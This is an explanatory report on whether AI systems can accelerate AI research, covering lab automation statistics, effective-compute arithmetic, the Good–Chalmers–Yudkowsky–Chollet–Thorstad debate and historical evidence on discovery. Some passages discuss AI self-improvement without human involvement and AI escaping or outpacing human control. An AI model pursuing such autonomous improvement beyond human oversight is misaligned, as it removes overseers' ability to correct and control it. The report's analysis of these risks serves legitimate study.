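# Could AI systems accelerate the design of more capable AI systems?

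## What would it mean for AI to speed up the design of AI?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. By 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI models were using those models every day to write research code, run experiments and fix their own software.

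Observers disagree about how much this matters: some take the companies' practice as a sign that fully automated AI research is on its way, while others see one more software tool. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, brought experts together to discuss the question. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026, reports that they reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. The question is difficult partly because people use the same few phrases for quite different claims, and it helps to know first what building a model involves.

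### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Most are large language models, which are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. People don't set the weights by hand. Instead, a training program feeds the network data and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the network's outputs. Researchers design the training procedure. They lay out the network, choose the data, set the rule for adjusting the weights, and design the later stages in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards.

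A change to that procedure starts as an idea, say a new mix of training data, which someone turns into code. The team first tries it on small models, because a full-sized run is too expensive for an untested idea. They repeat the more promising trials at larger scale, since some gains vanish as models grow. The changes that still help go into the large training run, where engineers watch for bugs, hardware faults and odd behaviour. The team then tests what the finished model can do and whether it is safe to release, and the results suggest the next ideas. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* describes much the same process and adds that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

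AI systems can contribute at every one of these steps, though very unevenly. Most of these systems are agents, which are language models with tools that let them edit files, run programs and look at the results. OpenAI's second post, *Research acceleration update*, published in November 2026, estimates how often its agents finish a task without human help. The rate is 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them, and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 58 per cent for analytical tasks and 43 per cent for work on research infrastructure. These estimates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and that choice shifts as the models improve, so a rate can change even when the agents' skill does not.

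Ideas still come mostly from people. OpenAI's researchers gave people most of the credit for the key ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Staff who work on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Those who work on the first and largest stage said they had developed some solutions jointly with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. In an outside test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing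 time on experiments.

Some of the work of developing AI is hardly research. For instance, people look for new sources of training data, and Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that it may be some time before an AI system can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

### Computing power and better methods

Progress in AI comes broadly from more computing power and better ways of using it. "Compute" means computing power, or the total amount of calculation that a job takes. Training compute is what goes into making a particular model. Experiment compute is what researchers use to test ideas, separately from the final training run. The same chips can often serve for either, so a laboratory that uses more compute for experiments has less left for training the model.

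Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. The standard example is AlexNet, a network that set a record in 2012 on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that the compute needed to match AlexNet's result has since fallen by a factor of about three each year, or about 27 over three years. They attribute most of the gain to many small changes that added up, and only a little to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

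Effective compute combines the two sources by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency from better methods. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 100 units of compute this year and another with 400 units next year, and in the meantime better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. The second model has an effective compute of 1,200 units by this year's standard, twelve times that of the first.

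Genewein and colleagues make the same calculation for the whole field. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and methods improve about threefold. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. They warn that each factor is uncertain, and they also cite an estimate of sixfold yearly gains from methods, which would double the product. Effective compute is also not the same as capability. If each further step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, a tenfold rise every year produces only steady progress.

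AI research agents most directly affect the methods factor. If they raised the yearly gain from threefold to fourfold, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year instead of elevenfold, with no additional chips. But testing new methods takes experiment compute. If a laboratory's agents propose a hundred ideas a week and its chips can test only ten, a hundred more proposals won't help unless the agents also get better at choosing which ten to test. OpenAI says compute is one of the limits on its own research and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

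### Contribution, acceleration and compounding

Discussions of this subject often conflate three claims. The first is that AI contributes to AI design by doing some of the work. The second is that AI accelerates progress, so that better models arrive sooner than they would have without its help. The third and strongest is that this acceleration compounds, because the better models speed up the research that produces still better ones.

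AI can contribute a lot to research without speeding it up much. In a project that lasts 100 days, for example, researchers might spend 40 days writing code and 60 choosing ideas, waiting for chips and interpreting results. An agent that made the coding four times faster would cut the project to 70 days, a speed-up of 1.43. Even an agent that wrote all the code instantly would cut it only to 60 days, a speed-up of 1.67. In discussing its own figures, OpenAI says that as automation proceeds, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

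Acceleration does not have to compound. If a tool made all research at a laboratory 25 per cent faster, ten years' work would take eight. The laboratory would keep working at that faster pace, but it would not speed up any further.

Suppose a laboratory builds a series of tools, each of which makes research 25 per cent faster than before, including the research that leads to the next tool. If the first takes twelve months and each of the others requires the same amount of work, the second takes 9.6 months, the third 7.7, the fourth 6.1 and the fifth 4.9. After a little over forty months, the laboratory has five tools and works about three times as fast as it did at the start. Without the feedback, five tools would have taken sixty months. An "intelligence explosion" is recursive self-improvement that follows this pattern, with each round of progress coming faster than the last, for many rounds.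 If the pattern continued indefinitely, the laboratory would have infinitely many tools within sixty months, so one of the assumptions has to fail before then.

The speedup could level off early. If the first tool makes research 25 per cent faster and each later tool brings half the gain of the one before (12.5 per cent, then 6.25), research never gets past about 1.6 times its original speed, even though each tool still helps to build the next. Which of these cases is closer to the truth depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, which economists' growth models try to capture.

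### What improves itself?

The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes a "hard" version of self-improvement from an "easy" one. In the hard version, a system rewrites its own code to make a new version of itself, with the same memories and goals, that runs more efficiently or learns from less data. In the easy version, AI systems become good enough at research to take over from the human researchers and build other, better AI systems.

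In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators published a blog post describing something closer to direct editing. They claimed that GPT-6 Astra had repaired a known fault by changing the weights of a small language model, which raised that model's score on a mathematics test sixfold. But the models Astra altered were thousands of times smaller than Astra itself, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who took no part in the work, thought it likely that Astra could do this only because its training had included earlier experiments by people. Astra also did not change its own weights.

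In the ordinary case, people at a laboratory decide which ideas to pursue, while the current model writes much of the code, monitors the training runs and perhaps generates some of the training data. The result is a successor with entirely new weights, which the staff use for the old model's jobs. The laboratory improves as a whole, people and models together, without any program editing itself. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Mint in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that this has been going on for years, since developers already use one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

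Not everyone would call that recursive self-improvement. The broadest definition is in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord. It includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it. The system may improve its own files or build an entirely new system. The gains may explode, multiply the speed of progress by some fixed amount, or quickly peter out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term much more strictly. Its *Technical primer* (November 2026) calls the growing delegation of research work to AI "AI R&D automation", and uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the end point at which the process needs no human intervention.

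Whether recursive self-improvement has begun therefore depends on the definition. It plainly has under Ord's, but not under AISI's, since *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no publicly known system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. AISI described self-improvement without human involvement as "a lot closer in recent months" in a letter to the British prime minister, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. That would puzzle a reader who had Ord's broader definition in mind, because in that sense the process was already under way.

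Some definitions also assume that AI speeds up AI progress, which is the claim that needs evidence. CSET's workshop report uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research, and OpenAI defines recursive self-improvement as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" in Ord's broad sense, which leaves the speed and the outcome open. "AI research automation" means handing over to AI systems work that goes into building AI, whether or not progress speeds up as a result. "Full automation" means that no human takes part in that work.

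### Which evidence bears on which claim

Records of who did the work can show where AI contributes to AI research, but not how much sooner the next model will arrive as a result. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its production systems, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. At OpenAI, by mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. OpenAI also sorts its agents' work into six phases of AI research: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The list comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, where Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed a new way to track the automation of AI research.

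Evidence of acceleration has to include a comparison with what would have happened without AI. The simplest measure is uplift, the factor by which AI increases what a researcher or engineer gets done in a given time. In a survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the typical respondent estimated it at about four. The company's engineers were also merging roughly eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says these figures probably overstate the true gain. Even an accurate uplift figure for individuals is a poor guide to the gain for the laboratory as a whole, for the reason the 100-day project illustrates.

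Measures of results come closer. They include how fast new models gain on a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, and how fast the compute needed for a fixed result falls. But the causes of these changes are hard to identify. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in 2026 than in 2025, and they used agents more, but they also had much more compute. Outsiders can do little to separate the effects of agents and compute. Sarma and colleagues note that laboratories do not systematically report how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas.

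Compounding is even harder to detect, because a single year of fast progress could come from a one-off tool or from the early part of an endless series of improvements. Telling them apart would require measurements over several generations of models, or a good estimate of how much additional progress a given increase in research effort brings. People will also interpret the same measurements differently. If an agent monitors training runs well, someone who thinks engineering labour limits progress will conclude that a large part of the job is done, while someone who thinks progress depends on choosing the right ideas may consider it unimportant. For this reason, CSET concluded that new data might not settle the experts' disagreement, and that it may be difficult either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

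## Can a mind discover principles that lead to better minds?

Recursive self-improvement can continue only as long as each generation discovers principles that make the next one better at discovery. Mathematicians and philosophers argued about whether such principles exist, and whether a mind could find them, long before there were AI systems to test.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good developed the idea in stages. In his *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1951), he suggested that a machine would probably overtake people intellectually once it could do its own programming. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he set the threshold at a machine "good enough" to design a better one. The version people still cite comes from his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

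Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The definition doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine, so Good has to establish that separately. The definition also compares the machine with any single person, but modern AI systems are the work of thousands of researchers, who rely on chip factories, software libraries and decades of published work. A machine could be a better designer than each of these people and still be worse than all of them together. Running many copies of it might close the gap, if there were enough chips.

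Good also moves quickly from "better than people at designing machines" to "able to design something better than itself". Suppose people working at the limit of their ability build a machine that scores 100 on some test of intelligence. A better designer might build one that scores 200, or 101, or might find that nothing above 100 is possible. An explosion requires the gains to stay large for many rounds, and Good gives no reason to expect that. He thought nobody could guess what principles the later machines would devise, which assumes there are principles to find.

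### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers tried to fill these gaps. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Each premise holds only if no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

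For the first premise, Chalmers points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it faster. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible. A learning algorithm probably is, because its designers can refine it or train it for longer.

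The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis": a more intelligent system is also a better designer of intelligent systems, and its skill as a designer grows in proportion to its intelligence. Chalmers's formal version requires the increase in design ability to be at least proportionate. Let G(x) be how much of some ability a system x has, and let G′(x) be the most of that ability that x could build into another system. For any two systems a and b in the line of descent, where a has more of the ability than b, the thesis requires that

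G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose people can build a first machine with δ times as much G as they have, where δ is greater than 1. By the thesis, that machine can build something at least δ times as good as the best its makers could build. Its successor therefore has at least δ² times human G, and the nth machine has at least δⁿ times. If each generation gains 10 per cent, the 49th machine has more than a hundred times the G of the people who built the first.

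The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on the thesis. If each gain were only half the last, as with the laboratory's tools in the earlier example, a first gain of 10 per cent would lead to a total gain of no more than about 21 per cent. Chalmers considers diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. But he expects a 10 per cent gain to bring breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent. As an example, he says that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

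The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that Turing's example is far too little evidence. He notes that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all. These criticisms seem right, since a single case from the 1930s and 1940s can't support a claim about dozens of successive generations of machines.

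Whether an increase in intelligence is "proportionate" also depends on the scale used to measure it. Thorstad cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess and Go programs' Elo ratings, and concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds by ten, so the same gains are exponential when measured in odds. Chalmers accepts that his argument will fail on some rescaled measure of intelligence even if it succeeds on another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* adds that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume that all minds can be ranked on a single scale.

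To avoid that assumption, Chalmers lets G stand for one specific ability, such as programming. His argument then works only if other abilities improve along with programming. For example, if machines became better programmers without getting better at judging which experiments were worth running, the explosion might be limited to programming.

The thesis also measures progress in generations rather than years. Chalmers argues that the generations would follow quickly because the machines' hardware would be much faster than brains. But if each generation took twice as long to develop as the one before, the tenth would take 512 times as long as the first, however good the designers had become.

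### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes several mechanisms by which progress might come suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, wrote it as part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

In a cascade, one change makes a different change possible. Farming led to regular trade, trade created debts, and debt records led to writing. Farming also fed cities, where some people could spend their lives thinking about one subject. Yudkowsky suspects that human brains pulled ahead of chimpanzee brains in a similar way. Modelling other people's minds led to language, language to politics, and politics to more pressure to be clever, while natural selection worked at its usual speed. He presents this as a guess, since fossils don't show the order of events.

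In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and physicists write k for the average number of further splits each one causes. At a k of 0.9994, one split leads on average to a total of about 1,700 before the reaction dies out. When Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI might have a similar threshold, though he calls the analogy inexact because nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code repeatedly. Readers of his post objected that he had no model of AI like the precise one that let Fermi predict when the reaction would take off.

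An insight is knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, some creatures evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, and later a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers. Eventually they have so many special cases that general addition wouldn't help them further, so they never evolve it. A person who understands addition doesn't need the special cases. Yudkowsky concedes that insights don't repeat like cycles, since nobody could reuse the method that led Newton to calculus to get a calculus twice as powerful.

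Yudkowsky's fourth source of sudden progress is recursion, in which a mind improves the process that produces its improvements. A chemist who learns about a new reaction doesn't necessarily find the next one any faster, but if she learns to design better experiments, her later discoveries come sooner.

Random mutation and selection produced the eye and the brain in small steps, but the process of evolution itself has changed very little. There are partial exceptions, such as the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, which made many later adaptations easier to evolve. People can generalise and plan ahead, and they have improved their own methods with writing, mathematics and science, but they still think with brains that they can't redesign. A program that could rewrite its own methods of thinking could also redesign the system that does the thinking.

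A program that can improve its own code may still run out of improvements. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on its own code. Suppose this makes the compiler 20 per cent faster, and it uses the extra speed to look for more optimisations. By Yudkowsky's calculation, the next version is 24 per cent faster than the original and the one after that 24.8 per cent, and the gains never exceed 25 per cent. Eurisko, a program from the 1980s that could modify its own rules for discovery, also ran out of improvements. Yudkowsky attributes this to a lack of insight, so his argument requires insight and recursion to occur together. His account of how they might combine is plausible, but it doesn't give a value for k.

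### Hanson on content and tools

Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, doubted that one architectural insight would put a project far ahead of its rivals. He thought minds are powerful mostly because they contain many facts, skills and small special-purpose tools, which take a long time to accumulate. A project with a brilliant new design would still need most of these, and would have to collect them slowly or get them from other people, who could meanwhile copy or buy the design. For the same reason, he had more sympathy than Yudkowsky for Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

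The two also disagreed about what counts as recursion. Yudkowsky had suggested that inventions like Douglas Engelbart's computer mouse make people perhaps 10 per cent better at solving problems. Hanson asked whether he really believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10 per cent more productive than one with 1950 equipment. Yudkowsky replied that most of the office worker's gain was irrelevant, because only the part that goes into building better tools can compound. That answer is fair, but it weakens his own case, since a large improvement in a mind's abilities may likewise do little for its ability to improve itself.

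Yudkowsky answered the argument about content by suggesting that people may need a huge store of special cases only because they haven't found the general rule, like the creatures in his parable. He also pointed to chimpanzees, which share most of our genes but never built a civilisation. Hanson attributed much of that difference to culture, since humans could pass on what they learned. Both explanations fit the comparison with chimpanzees, but the timing of later human growth favours Hanson's. People with modern brains lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, so the brain alone did not produce the fast growth that followed.

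Yudkowsky gave a better example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero, which had a simpler design, started without any human games and became far better than any human after playing against itself for three days. In Go, at least, a good learning method replaced centuries of accumulated knowledge. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and each game takes so little computing power that a computer can play millions. An AI experiment can take much more, and the researcher may not be able to tell whether the result will hold at a larger scale.

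### Can a mind understand something as complex as itself?

Some people think no mind could design its equal, because it would have to understand something as complex as itself. François Chollet, who created the neural network software library Keras, made a related point in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He wrote that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed an intelligence, so a single human clearly can't do it in one lifetime (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018).

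Chollet's count is weak evidence of what people can do together. Almost none of those billions tried, and until recently none of them had a computer. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner either, yet companies build airliners by dividing up the work and writing things down.

Designers don't have to understand what they make, though the more general objection assumes they do. Evolution made brains without understanding anything. The developers of a language model understand its training procedure, which is fairly compact, but nobody can fully interpret the resulting weights. Designers who don't know why something works have to find improvements by trial and error, and each trial takes time and chips. The difficulty of understanding a mind may therefore slow its improvement a good deal without preventing it.

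### Are there general principles to find?

There may also be no general principles to discover. Chollet argued that "general" intelligence doesn't exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. On this view, octopuses and humans are each intelligent only at the kinds of problems their own way of life involves.

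The theorem is true, but it gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, and we don't live in one of those. Yudkowsky's reply explains this with a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula from probability theory, says that after M heads and N tails the chance that the next toss comes up heads is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, the formula gives heads a probability of 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about two thirds. Someone using it can eventually learn any bias without knowing anything about the coin in advance. But if heads and tails alternate perfectly, the formula keeps giving a probability close to one half, while a person soon notices the pattern. Solomonoff induction is more general still. It is a mathematical ideal that considers every pattern a computer program could produce and favours the simpler ones. In a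 world with regularities, some methods are therefore more general than others, and the more general ones lose little when there is no pattern to find.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, so it doesn't show whether researchers can find more general methods that are also practical. The history of AI is better evidence, because people have already found some. Two of the most important are backpropagation and temporal-difference learning.

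Backpropagation determines which weights in a neural network to change after a mistake. It uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards from the error through each layer of the network. A single backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Altering each weight slightly and rerunning the network to see whether the error shrinks would take a million runs for a million weights. Researchers arrived at versions of backpropagation several times before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

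Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, lets a system learn from a long sequence of events without waiting for the end. Suppose a program thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of winning a board game, and one move later it thinks the chance is 70 per cent. It treats the later estimate as the better one and moves the earlier one part of the way towards it, say a tenth of the way, to 52 per cent. In general, if V is the estimated value of a position s, s′ is the next position and r is any reward received in between, the program makes the change

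V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where α sets the size of the correction and γ sets how much future rewards count. Over many games, information about the final result spreads back to the earliest moves.

Neither method required an understanding of the brain, though Good had believed that designers of an ultraintelligent machine would need to know more about the human brain, human thought, or both. The researchers did take hints from biology. The simple units in their networks loosely resemble neurons, and Sutton drew on psychologists' studies of how animals learn to predict rewards. But they worked out the methods as mathematics. Neuroscience researchers found only later, in the 1990s, that some dopamine-releasing brain cells behave much as Sutton's equation for temporal-difference learning would predict.

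These discoveries prove that human researchers can find short, general principles that let a machine learn things its designers don't know. They refute the claims that there are no general principles to find and that designers must first understand a mind like their own. They do not prove that people can build a mind better than theirs in every respect, or that many more principles of this quality remain. They also provide little evidence about whether each discovery speeds up the next. For decades, backpropagation improved image and speech recognition without making anyone noticeably better at inventing the next learning algorithm. It began to contribute directly to AI research only when networks trained with it could write code and help run experiments.

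### Environment and culture

Chollet's main argument was that the environment outside the brain currently limits human intelligence, and that civilisation holds most of that intelligence. Crivello quotes his summary of this argument in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. A brilliant person raised without language or schools would discover very little, and Chollet says children who grow up in the wild never develop ordinary human intelligence. He concludes that it is civilisation as a whole that improves itself, and that it has done so for a long time.

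Yudkowsky replied that children's brains depend on culture because children have always had it. Evolution had no reason to build in what the surroundings reliably provided, so this dependence doesn't show that a designer couldn't build a mind that works without culture. Engineers can do things natural selection never did, such as build with steel instead of bone.

A simpler reply is that AI systems have access to civilisation too. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and agents can use the same software and laboratories as human researchers. If civilisation is what improves itself, AI systems can join it as additional researchers. But Chollet's point about the environment still matters for speed. A cleverer researcher can learn more from each experiment, but the experiments still have to be run, and the evidence may come slowly.

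### Do good ideas run out?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are in shallow water and easy to catch, while those that remain are deeper and warier. He argues that nearly all research eventually becomes harder in this way, so each discovery takes more effort than the last. Because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, giving the work to machines won't remove it.

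Thorstad argues against the very strong claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. That growth would take many cycles of improvement, over which even a small decline in research productivity would matter. He allows that such a decline may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, so AI could still speed up AI research considerably for a while.

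Progress can also accelerate while ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI ability requires one and a half times as much research as the last, but also doubles the speed at which AI systems do research. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes nine and the third takes less than seven. If each doubling instead required three times as much research as the last, the doublings would take twelve, eighteen and twenty-seven months. Progress accelerates only if research ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns.

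He could still answer that this balance may change along the way. The world's population growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century, with the population rising from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model published in 1960 extended the trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites shows the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

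## What does the history of human discovery say about the returns to insight?

History can help answer whether research ability can outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Scholars have studied how particular discoveries happened, how long problems stayed unsolved, and how many researchers it took to keep a technology improving. Nearly all of this evidence comes from human researchers, who became far more numerous and got much better tools while their brains stayed the same.

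### Sudden insight

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the best-known account of a sudden discovery in a 1908 lecture, which he reprinted in *Science and Method*. Around 1880, he had spent two weeks trying to prove that a certain kind of function couldn't exist. One night, when black coffee kept him awake, he felt ideas colliding until pairs locked together. By morning he had shown that some of these functions did exist, and he named them Fuchsian functions. Later, as he stepped onto an omnibus during a geological excursion from Caen, he saw that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once and checked the result when he got home.

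Another French mathematician, Jacques Hadamard, collected similar stories in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). He described four stages: conscious work on a problem, a period away from it, a sudden idea, and checking that idea. Poincaré thought that the unconscious mind tries a great many combinations during the second stage and passes to the conscious mind mainly those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty. Hadamard agreed that invention consists largely of choosing among combinations.

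If they were right, a leap is the end of a long search, most of which the mathematician doesn't notice. Poincaré's idea on the omnibus also depended on decades of other people's work on non-Euclidean geometry. These accounts are weak evidence, since Poincaré was describing events nearly thirty years old and nobody counts the flashes of insight that turn out to be wrong. But they suggest that much of a researcher's skill lies in judging which ideas deserve attention.

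### Multiple discovery

Poincaré also had a rival, the German mathematician Felix Klein, who was studying the same functions. The two exchanged letters about them in 1881 and 1882. Both were working towards a result now known as the uniformisation theorem. Poincaré and Paul Koebe independently published the first complete proofs in 1907.

People often make the same discovery independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 such discoveries and inventions, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary ingredients.

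In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal case and that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because other researchers gave up when they saw the result in print. He still thought genius mattered, and described a genius as someone who makes alone the discoveries that many others would eventually have made between them. The physicist Lord Kelvin, for example, took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, so it would have taken many other scientists to replace him.

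The obvious weakness of lists like these is that they include only the coincidences. Two "identical" discoveries may also turn out to be quite different on closer inspection. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance could produce much the same pattern. In his model, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. If each apple attracts an average of m hands, the share that nobody touches is e⁻ᵐ, or 37 per cent when m is 1. The model predicts that two people will grab the same apple in 184 cases and three people in 61, compared with the 179 double and 51 triple discoveries that Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had counted.

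In this model, each picker has a 37 per cent chance of being the only one to reach for an apple. If discoveries work this way, losing one researcher usually doesn't change what the field finds in that period, but in a sizeable minority of cases it does. Gregor Mendel may have been one of those cases. He published his laws of heredity in 1866, and hardly anyone noticed until other botanists arrived at similar results in 1900. He was more than thirty years ahead, but biology gained very little from his insight during that time.

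### How long do problems stay open?

Mathematics has unusually clear records, because historians can often date both a conjecture and its proof. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal took conjectures that appeared on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked in 2020 whether their status had changed. She estimated what fraction remained open after a given number of years, using a method that also accounts for unsolved conjectures. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. This curve implies that an open problem has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being solved each year, however long it has been open.

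Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied another Wikipedia sample, with 60 settled conjectures and 84 open ones. They estimated that an open conjecture has about a 1 per cent chance of being settled each year, which means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of about 69. Both samples consist of famous problems, and a conjecture that someone proves within a month rarely becomes famous. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list lacked many problems that had taken between a few years and a few decades to solve.

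Hisano and Sornette found that the number of conjectures rose by about 2 per cent a year, close to the growth rate of the world population, which they used as a rough guide to the number of mathematicians. Although there are far more mathematicians than in 1850, there may therefore be no more per conjecture, so a constant chance of solution doesn't show that additional mathematicians achieve little. Hisano and Sornette concluded that the data were too sparse, and the conditions too changeable, to determine whether mathematicians had become more productive.

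Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, found no significant change in the time from conjecture to proof across 61 conjectures proved since 1960. This result is also hard to interpret, because solving an old problem raises the average. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, more than 350 years after it was conjectured, so a major achievement looks like slow progress in these data. The data also don't cover recent AI systems, which solved more than half of a set of research problems called First Proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

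### How often does technology jump ahead?

AI Impacts, the research group that also published Bergal's data, has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs. The researchers compared each new data point with what they would have expected from the earlier trend. For example, suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, which the researchers call a discontinuity of 95 years.

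AI Impacts found ten events that clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead, and 53 others that produced smaller or less certain jumps. About a third of the trends contained a large, clear jump, but the researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain them, so the true proportion for technology in general is probably lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately checked 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. It guesses that about four of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and says even that might be too high.

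Only some of the ten events depended on a new scientific insight. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes two that did. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half to twice the power of TNT for a given weight. The first nuclear weapons, which relied on the recent discovery of fission, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. In 1987, physicists found a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at more than 90 kelvin, though theorists had long thought the limit was about 30.

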